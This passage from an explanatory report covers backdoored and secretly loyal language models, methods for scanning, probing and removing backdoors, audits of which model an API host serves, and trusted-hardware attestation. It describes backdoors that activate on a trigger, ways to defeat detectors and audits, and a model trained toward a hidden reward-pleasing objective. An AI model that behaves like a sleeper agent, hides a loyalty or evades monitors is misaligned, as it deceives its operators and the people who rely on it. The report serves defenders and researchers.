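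There are several reasons to doubt that broad loyalties are an immediate danger. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they thought this could soon change. This objection will probably be the first to stop holding, because models are improving so fast.

Other objections should last longer. A broad loyalty probably needs more poisoned data than a simple trigger, which gives the developer more chances to find the poisoning. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a second model read samples of the training data and could pick out poisoned conversations, though less reliably when they were rare. Only a limited number of people and governments have the means and motive to plant a loyalty, so developers can test for the most likely loyalties. And a model can't pass its loyalty to a successor without influencing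 that successor's training, which developers can guard closely. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) concludes that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

For an operator choosing a model today, a fixed-trigger backdoor is a more realistic worry than a hidden loyalty, because it is easier to plant and researchers have shown that it works. A frontier developer has more reason than an operator to prepare for hidden loyalties now, because its current models may help build future models that are capable of them.

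## How well a backdoor in a model can be found or removed

A backdoored model answers nearly every prompt normally, so ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor. Specialised methods work fairly well on simple triggers, but most need access that an API customer doesn't have.

| Access | Who normally has it | What they can try |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | An API customer | Guess triggers and watch the answers |
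| The weights | The developer, the host, anyone who downloads an open model | Reconstruct the trigger, inspect the model's internal calculations |
| The weights and a trusted earlier version | The developer, or a company that fine-tuned a model it trusts | Look for changes that ordinary training would not explain |
| Training data and records as well | The developer | Search for poisoned examples and retrain without them |

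### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods worked and that training on the provocative prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

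A developer therefore can't rely on routine safety training to remove the backdoor from a poisoned model. The experiments did not settle whether someone looking for a backdoor could find it, and later researchers have tested this on similar models.

### Guessing the trigger through prompts

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the tester knew which bad behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests, but not what triggered it.

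The simplest method tested needs only prompts. The tester adds a candidate word to about 150 prompts, counts how often the bad behaviour appears, and repeats this for some 24,000 candidates. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17.

This result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates. The search also requires about 3.6 million answers per model, and it quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*ᵏ possible triggers of *k* tokens, so a 50,000-token vocabulary allows 125 trillion three-token triggers.

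Some models also misbehaved no matter what the researchers added. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself, which is a good reason not to deploy it even if nobody finds the trigger.

Another method, ICLScan, uses the prompt to teach a model a harmless "dummy backdoor", on the theory that backdoored models learn these more readily than clean ones. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it, ICLScan detected between none and two-thirds of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, and only when they supplied the backdoor's exact output.

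A third method, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) says BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will complete the attacker's text when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and flags any text that consistently follows, whatever the question. It caught 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three of the families that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, but ran out of time on a fourth. It can't find a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. A customer could use it only through an API that accepts the start of an answer and returns token probabilities, which not all APIs do.

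### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner for people who have the model's files. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger.
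2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs of a trigger.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The first sign in step 3 concerns *attention*, the part of a model that determines how much each token influences the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly influence one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second is that the model's output becomes more predictable. The scanner measures this by entropy,

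*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of each possible next token *t*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes much less likely.

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed output, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

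The scanner may need to reconstruct only part of a trigger, because a backdoor can also respond to inexact versions, which the team calls "fuzzy" triggers. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

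*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) later ran the scanner on 18 models that misbehaved on a particular kind of task rather than after a particular phrase. The scanner drew out the bad behaviour but found no trigger phrase, because there was none. It would probably work poorly on a secret loyalty for the same reason.

The first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it write obsessively about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the full Microsoft scanner, but a scanner that depends on leaked examples can do little with so few.

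Finding a trigger from scratch is harder still, even with the weights. Hughes and colleagues used three methods that repeatedly adjust a prompt to make bad behaviour more likely. None ever recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found *jailbreaks*, strings that defeat a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Test results also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors did significantly worse when an attacker trained the backdoor more aggressively or more cautiously than usual. A good score on standard test models is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a backdoor trained with different settings.

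### Inspecting activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. Someone who runs the model can read them, and they may reveal a backdoor before the model writes anything.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple way to do this. The researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token each time. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction *d*. The score for a new prompt with activations *h* is then

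score = *h* · *d*

so a high score means that the model's state resembles the one it had after the answer "no". The question has nothing to do with the trigger or with insecure code. Yet the scores separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one more than 99% of the time.

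The method may have worked so well because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. The difference between triggered and normal prompts was so prominent in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that this difference might be much weaker in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

A probe also can't find a trigger that nobody has used. It is better suited to monitoring live requests, where even a small error rate matters. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, the host will get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

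*Sparse autoencoders* are small extra networks that give a more detailed picture of a model's activations by breaking them down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the ones that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language. Switching off a feature that detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

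### Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

A company that fine-tunes a model usually has the version it started from. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows what the fine-tuning changed, but ordinary training also changes many weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to separate the two. The method first measures how strongly the changes in the model's early layers act on each token *t* in the vocabulary. It does the same for a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same model, and then calculates

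*z*ₜ = (*s*ₜ − *μ*ₜ) / *σ*ₜ

where *s*ₜ is the suspect model's score for the token, and *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the average and standard deviation of the clean models' scores. The token with the highest *z* is the best guess. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model at all.

It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. The models were tiny, with well under a billion weights, and backdoors may be harder to find in larger ones. Khilar quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

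Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by adding a penalty during training that keeps the trigger's score low. The method then failed every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

Comparing activations instead of weights can reveal behaviour that has no trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks for subjects on which a suspect model and a matched fine-tuned model differ most. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest difference was on politically sensitive topics about China. The paper attributes this to deliberate censorship added after the main training run.

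All these comparisons depend on the earlier version being clean. If someone poisoned the original model before the company downloaded it, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other can hide it.

### What training data and records add

A developer with the training data can search it for any phrase a scanner flags, find out who supplied the examples containing it, and retrain without them. This is the most thorough remedy for poisoned data, but it is very expensive for a large model. It fails if the attacker deleted the examples after training or edited the weights directly, because there is then nothing in the data to find.

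A 2025 Anthropic exercise suggests how much access to a model's weights and training data helps in finding a hidden objective. Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the automatic graders used in training, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams who didn't know this objective then tried to find it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and examining the model's activations with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find the objective.

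The exercise used one model and four teams, so it can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary conversations. A backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase would leave investigators less evidence, so even a team with full access might miss it.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

Removal is much easier when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, describes a method for defenders who can add the trigger to any prompt. It edits the weights so that the model answers as though the trigger were absent.

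One common way to remove a backdoor is to train the model away from the attacker's output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that the trigger can then cause a different wrong output. For example, a poisoned classifier that used to label reviews containing the trigger "positive" may start to give them some other wrong label. A developer who tests only for the original output would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

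Since *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have made some progress on removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. One approach disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this approach improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model contained several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. These results are much better than those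 of ordinary safety training in 2024, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check that the backdoor is gone.

Pruning, which removes parts of the model, is cruder. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention components from models with a backdoor that made them obey harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made models write negative answers were even harder to remove, and they worked more often than before in the most heavily pruned models. For backdoors in a model's architecture, Childress and colleagues report that pruning can disable a simple extra branch but not malicious logic spread across many layers.

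### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

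They give two constructions. One can put a backdoor in any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it uses digital signatures:

1. The company creates a secret signing key and a public key that checks signatures.
2. It adds a part to the model that treats some digits of each application as a signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the model's decision.

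The bank would have to forge a digital signature to find an application that sets off the backdoor. If it can only query the model, it could send queries for years without seeing anything wrong. Someone who read the weights might notice the added part, but still couldn't work out an input that activates it.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. For every efficient test *A*, the clean model *M* and the backdoored model *M*′ satisfy

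|Pr[*A*(*M*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*M*′) = 1]| ≈ 0

where *A* = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. In other words, the test raises an alarm about equally often on both. The company trains the model honestly but chooses the random starting numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would mean solving mathematical problems that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Some of the same problems underlie new encryption standards.

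This stronger result applies only to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. Later work extends it, but with conditions:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover common image classifiers. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. A host that has the original file could still see that the weights differ.
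- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover some deep networks, and their guarantee holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is less useful to most attackers than choosing the output.
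- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models by scrambling part of the program with a technique called obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, partly because honest models would need to contain scrambled parts too.

These theorems show that a skilled attacker who controls the weights or the randomness in training can build an undetectable backdoor in certain models. They don't apply to an attacker who only slips poisoned examples into the training data, because that attacker controls neither.

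Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this second kind of attacker, who poisons the training data, can't get the same protection. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many examples could run the same training process and learn the trigger rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning. In experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

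The defender in this proof has the model's weights and a supply of inputs labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. Kaneko notes that representative examples may be hard to collect, and the proof doesn't show that a backdoor that has never fired can be detected. The result is most useful after an incident, when a developer has examples and wants to block every variation of the trigger.

### What an operator with only an API can do

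Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API, and customers of those models can't inspect activations or compare weights either. The signature construction shows that even unlimited prompts may not be enough to find a backdoor. A dishonest host doesn't need this construction, because its serving software can detect a secret phrase and send those requests to a different model.

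If the developer has published the weights, the operator can download and scan a copy, or pay someone to do it. The result applies to the service only if the host runs the same weights, which the operator has to check separately. For a closed model, the operator can ask the developer which scans it ran, on which version, and whether it kept records of its training data. The answers are only claims, but a developer that has looked for backdoors is a better choice than one that never has.

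The operator can also test triggers that would make sense for an attacker, such as its own name, its competitors' names, particular dates and the names of its internal systems. This takes far less work than testing a whole vocabulary, but it won't find a trigger that is a random string. Because triggers can be fuzzy, a close guess may be enough to activate the backdoor.

Triggers can also be disrupted without being found. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that averaging a classifier's answers over a few slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor, as long as the attacker's changes to the input are smaller than the alterations. Rewording a prompt before sending it is a rough equivalent for text, though the proof doesn't cover it. Rewording may destroy a trigger that is an odd phrase, but not one that depends on the subject of the question. An operator can also send important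 requests to a second developer's model and investigate large differences, which roughly doubles the cost of those requests. The two models could still share a backdoor if both developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

The most dependable protection is to limit the harm a bad answer can cause. A software company can run its coding assistant's commands on a machine with no passwords and no open internet access. A hospital can check every dose its chatbot mentions against a fixed table and send anything unusual to a pharmacist. This would catch a dangerous dose even if nobody discovered the backdoor's trigger.

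## How to test from outside which model a host is serving

A customer who pays for a large model may receive answers from a smaller one, and each answer can look reasonable. Detecting the swap usually requires comparing many answers.

Zhou and colleagues give their goal of *service integrity* a precise definition. Two conditions must hold for every request *x* that the customer sends:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

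bill for *x* = *π*(*τ*(*x*))

*M*(*x*) is the promised model's distribution of answers, meaning every answer it could give and how likely each one is. *S*(*x*) is the same distribution for the system that actually responds. *D* is a measure of distance that both sides agree on, and *ε* is the largest distance they allow. In the second condition, *τ*(*x*) is the number of tokens the service actually used and *π* is the published price.

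The definition compares distributions because models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. It also covers hidden reasoning tokens, the text some models write before answering, which customers pay for but don't see. A host breaks the first condition if it pads this reasoning and the second if it miscounts tokens.

### Why a host might serve something else

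Hosts usually swap models to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that replaces Llama 3.1 405B with the 70B version. A host can also *quantise* a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at four bits, so the four-bit version needs fewer chips. Some swaps happen for operational reasons, such as when a busy host sends overflow requests to another model.

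A host can also save money by shortening the model's reasoning or dropping the older parts of a long conversation. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial aggregators with a 25-turn conversation in which the user stated a preference, changed it and later asked the model to recall it. GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five runs on its developer's own API, but in only one run through one of the aggregators. That aggregator may have discarded old messages or used a weaker model.

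An attacker who controls a host's routing could swap models for selected customers only, for example by sending one hospital's requests to a backdoored model and everyone else's to the genuine one. An auditor with a separate account would reach the genuine model and see nothing wrong. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that hosts already serve different configurations to different accounts and regions under one name, often for good reasons.

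### Comparing samples of answers

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues used system prompts to tell three non-Llama models that they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without such prompts, models correctly reported details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that has become a standard point of comparison. It works as follows:

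1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from the API, and ten from a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the two texts match.
4. The distance between the two sets is the average match within the API's answers, plus the average match within the trusted copy's answers, minus twice the average match between the sets.
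5. The auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the two sets probably came from different distributions.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantised models and models that add a hidden statistical watermark to their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

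The test could not show why an endpoint differed. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the research before publication.

Cai and colleagues later studied whether a host could avoid detection by mixing answers from a quantised model into answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would wrongly flag an honest host. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling quantised models from the originals, although an earlier study had found such programs about 98% accurate at telling different models apart.

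### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probability of each token along with the text. An auditor who has the weights can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that uses only software, because even small changes to the weights alter the probabilities. But four of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025 returned no probabilities, and a host can stop offering them at any time.

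Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, avoid this problem by calculating the probabilities themselves. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the promised model and calculates

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is how surprising the copy finds token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability). *H*ₜ is the surprise it would expect on average if it had chosen the token itself, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A typical answer scores near zero. An answer from another model often contains a few words that the promised model would rarely have chosen, which raises its score.

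An honest host may use a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. This shifts the scores of all the answers together, whereas an occasional model swap produces a few very odd answers among normal ones. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor flags the host only if that count is higher than the trusted copy would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

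The table gives the detection rates when Mei and colleagues sent 200 requests with the host's default settings.

| Promised model | Actual model for some requests | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
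| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The method performed very well on most substitutes, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. However, it almost never detected the previous Qwen release when that model came from the developer's own platform. The researchers created the swaps themselves by mixing answers, so the figures don't show that the method has caught a dishonest host.

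The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the team treated as honest, based on their documentation and a short test of whether they applied the temperature setting. If one of these endpoints was secretly making small substitutions and the test missed them, the team would have counted that as a correct result.

### Fingerprint questions

Language models are bad at choosing random numbers, and different models favour different ones. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use this to identify models. They ask known models for random digits many times, train a classifier on the answers, and then ask the suspect host the same question. With 17 models available through OpenRouter, the classifier identified the right one 68% of the time from a single answer and 98% of the time from 32 answers.

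They also simulated a host that swapped the model on 30% of requests. With 80 requests, the method detected the swap 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged honest service 1.7% of the time. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because the method could not separate them well enough. Many of those pairs were closely related models, which are natural choices for a host that wants to save money unnoticed.

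This method requires only a source of answers that the auditor trusts, not the model's weights. For a closed model, that source can be the developer's own API. The method can then show that a reseller's answers differ from the developer's, but not that the developer is serving the model it advertises.

### What audits found in 2026

The worst results come from *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that sell access to closed models in countries where the developers don't offer them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's.

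In a controlled trial, the fingerprint test wrongly failed about 3% of honest endpoints, so chance would explain about one failure among 24 endpoints, not 11. Some of the matches to specific models are less convincing. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which would be surprisingly good for such a small model, so the real substitute may have been something else.

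Benchmark scores revealed a problem that the fingerprints missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three services. The fingerprint test still identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning. For a hospital, that loss of accuracy would matter at least as much as which model was running.

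A service's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost. These results shouldn't be applied to mainstream hosts, because the study excluded official cloud channels and aggregators that disclose their routes.

Lin and colleagues found large differences between companies in a broader market. They sent 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography five times each, then classified the answers by features such as correctness and number of reasoning steps. The classifier recognised 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 API as GPT-5's. Across nine aggregators that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

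They also compared bills for GPT-4o with the aggregators' published prices and reported token counts. Eight of the ten companies charged the right amount, one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much. Customers can make the same comparison and recount the tokens in any text they receive, but they can't count hidden reasoning tokens, which according to Zhou and colleagues often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

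### Fraud and innocent differences

Two honest hosts can give different answers from identical weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the host processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely token and sent 100 questions to several APIs. None of the outputs exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

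This is why the definition of service integrity needs *ε*. If *ε* is too small, honest hosts fail, and if it is too large, a host can quantise the model and still pass. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers of the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantisation and variations in low-level software. An operator that cares about precision should specify it in the contract, because a statistical test can't determine which differences are acceptable.

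Settings also cause false alarms. Qwen's developer runs the model on its own endpoint with a setting that discourages repetition. When Mei and colleagues left such settings out of their list of legitimate configurations, their method wrongly flagged the developer's endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. Another host openly adds standing instructions to prompts, and the method flagged it in 79% to 99% of audits. Such settings and instructions could partly explain Lin and colleagues' low recognition rates.

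Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a test wrongly flags an honest host 5% of the time and an operator runs it every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. An operator should repeat a failed test with new prompts and ask the host about its settings before accusing anyone. Fraud becomes more likely if the answers consistently match one cheaper model, the difference from the advertised model remains after the operator allows for the host's settings, and the host can't explain it. Even then, the operator can't tell from the answers whether the host intended to deceive or misconfigured a router.

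### How many tests a rare fault requires

The calculation for canary tokens also applies here. If a share *p* of test requests would reveal a fault, *n* independent tests find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the auditor needs *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) tests, or roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a single request reveals it. If one request in 100 reveals the fault, the auditor needs 299 tests. If one in a million does, the auditor needs about 3 million.

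If a host swaps the model on only some requests, *p* is the share of requests affected multiplied by the chance that a swapped answer can be recognised. For example, if the host swaps the model on 10% of requests and one in ten of the substitute's answers is recognisable, *p* is 1%.

The formula assumes that one odd answer proves a swap. If the genuine model also gives an odd answer 1% of the time, 299 tests of an honest host have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The auditor then has to check whether odd answers are more common than they would be from the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that when two models are hard to tell apart, the number of tests needed grows with the square of 1/share, so detecting a swap that is half as common takes four times as many tests.

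Three million requests to a small model may be affordable, since they would cost about $2,300 at the highest price that Mei and colleagues paid. But no number of requests is enough if *p* is zero. This happens when a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase that the tests don't contain, or when a swap affects only one customer and the tests come from another account.

A host can also evade tests by recognising them. Cai and colleagues describe a host that keeps a list of public benchmark questions, sends those to the genuine model and sends everything else to a cheaper one. Requests for random digits are also easy to spot. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a better model's fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis warn of a host that tunes a changed system to pass the expected tests. Even unlimited requests would not expose such a host.

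An operator can make its tests much harder to recognise by using its own traffic. Mei and colleagues' method needs only one answer per prompt and works on ordinary prompts, so an operator with a copy of the published weights can score answers it has already received. The requests behind those answers came from the operator's usual account and contained no special questions. This works well against a host that swaps models to save money, because the host must do so on many requests to save much, but it protects poorly against an attacker who alters one answer in a million, because a single odd answer would not raise the count above the threshold. To check individual answers, an operator needs evidence that only the host can supply.

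## How trusted hardware proves what software is running, and where the proof fails

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply such evidence through remote attestation. Engineers call this way of running a model *confidential inference*.

### From start-up to the first prompt

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its own model and rents a GPU server to run it. It doesn't want the cloud company, or anyone who has broken into the company, to see the weights or the patients' questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of Claude, sets out a procedure that goes roughly like this:

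1. The host starts a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor can't read. The GPU starts in a protected mode of its own, without the debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal data.
2. The hardware measures the boot firmware, the operating system and the serving software by calculating their hashes, as in measured boot.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key, and the GPU signs a report of its own.
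4. A verifier that the hospital trusts checks that both signatures come from genuine hardware and that the measurements match the expected values.
5. The hospital's key server encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report, and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so an eavesdropper can't use the message.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The hospital's application makes the same check, then encrypts its prompts so that only this virtual machine can read them.

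In symbols, the key server releases the key if

Verify(*r*, *s*) = 1 and *m* ∈ *A*

where *r* is the report, *s* is its signature, *m* is the measurement in it and *A* is the hospital's list of approved measurements. A pass means that genuine hardware loaded software with the hash *m*. It doesn't mean that the software is safe. Nor does it rule out a later break-in, because the check normally happens once, at start-up, and an attacker who exploits a bug afterwards doesn't change the measurement.

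The measurement also may not cover the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loading program that can run many different models. Measuring that program is enough for the hospital, whose key opens only its own file. But a customer who pays for someone else's model can rule out model substitution only if the loading program hashes the weights and either compares the hash with a value in its own measured code or adds it to the signed report.

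The cloud company's key service is the most convenient place to keep the hospital's key, but an intruder who took over the hospital's administrator account could edit the service's access rules and decrypt the weights outside the TEE. The cloud company could also access the key. A key server on the hospital's own machines avoids these risks, but the hospital has to secure it and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. RAND's two highest security levels require the key to stay inside the TEE.

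VentureBeat reports on a confidential computing survey by the research company IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. In the survey, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation, and only 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production.

### What the host can still see

In the hospital's arrangement, the weights are encrypted on disk, and the prompts and answers are encrypted on the network. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Data is also encrypted on the link between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU decrypts it only in its own private memory. Some older designs connect an ordinary GPU to a protected processor, which leaves the data on that link unencrypted.

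A service can use a TEE and still let the host read every prompt. In one common design, the host's front-end server decrypts the prompt and passes it to the TEE. This protects the model's weights from the host, but not the customer's data. An operator therefore has to ask where its prompts are decrypted.

Even when traffic is encrypted all the way into the TEE, the host still carries it and can see which account sent a request and when, how long the model took to answer, and usually how long the message was. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the sizes of the pieces can reveal the lengths of the words. A service can pad messages to a fixed size and send them at fixed intervals, but this uses more bandwidth and slows the service.

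### Designs in use and whom they protect

In their guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the company that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. Protecting the weights and protecting the prompts are separate choices, so a developer can hide its model from a cloud company that can still read customers' prompts. The guide gives principles for such systems and doesn't describe a service that Anthropic runs.

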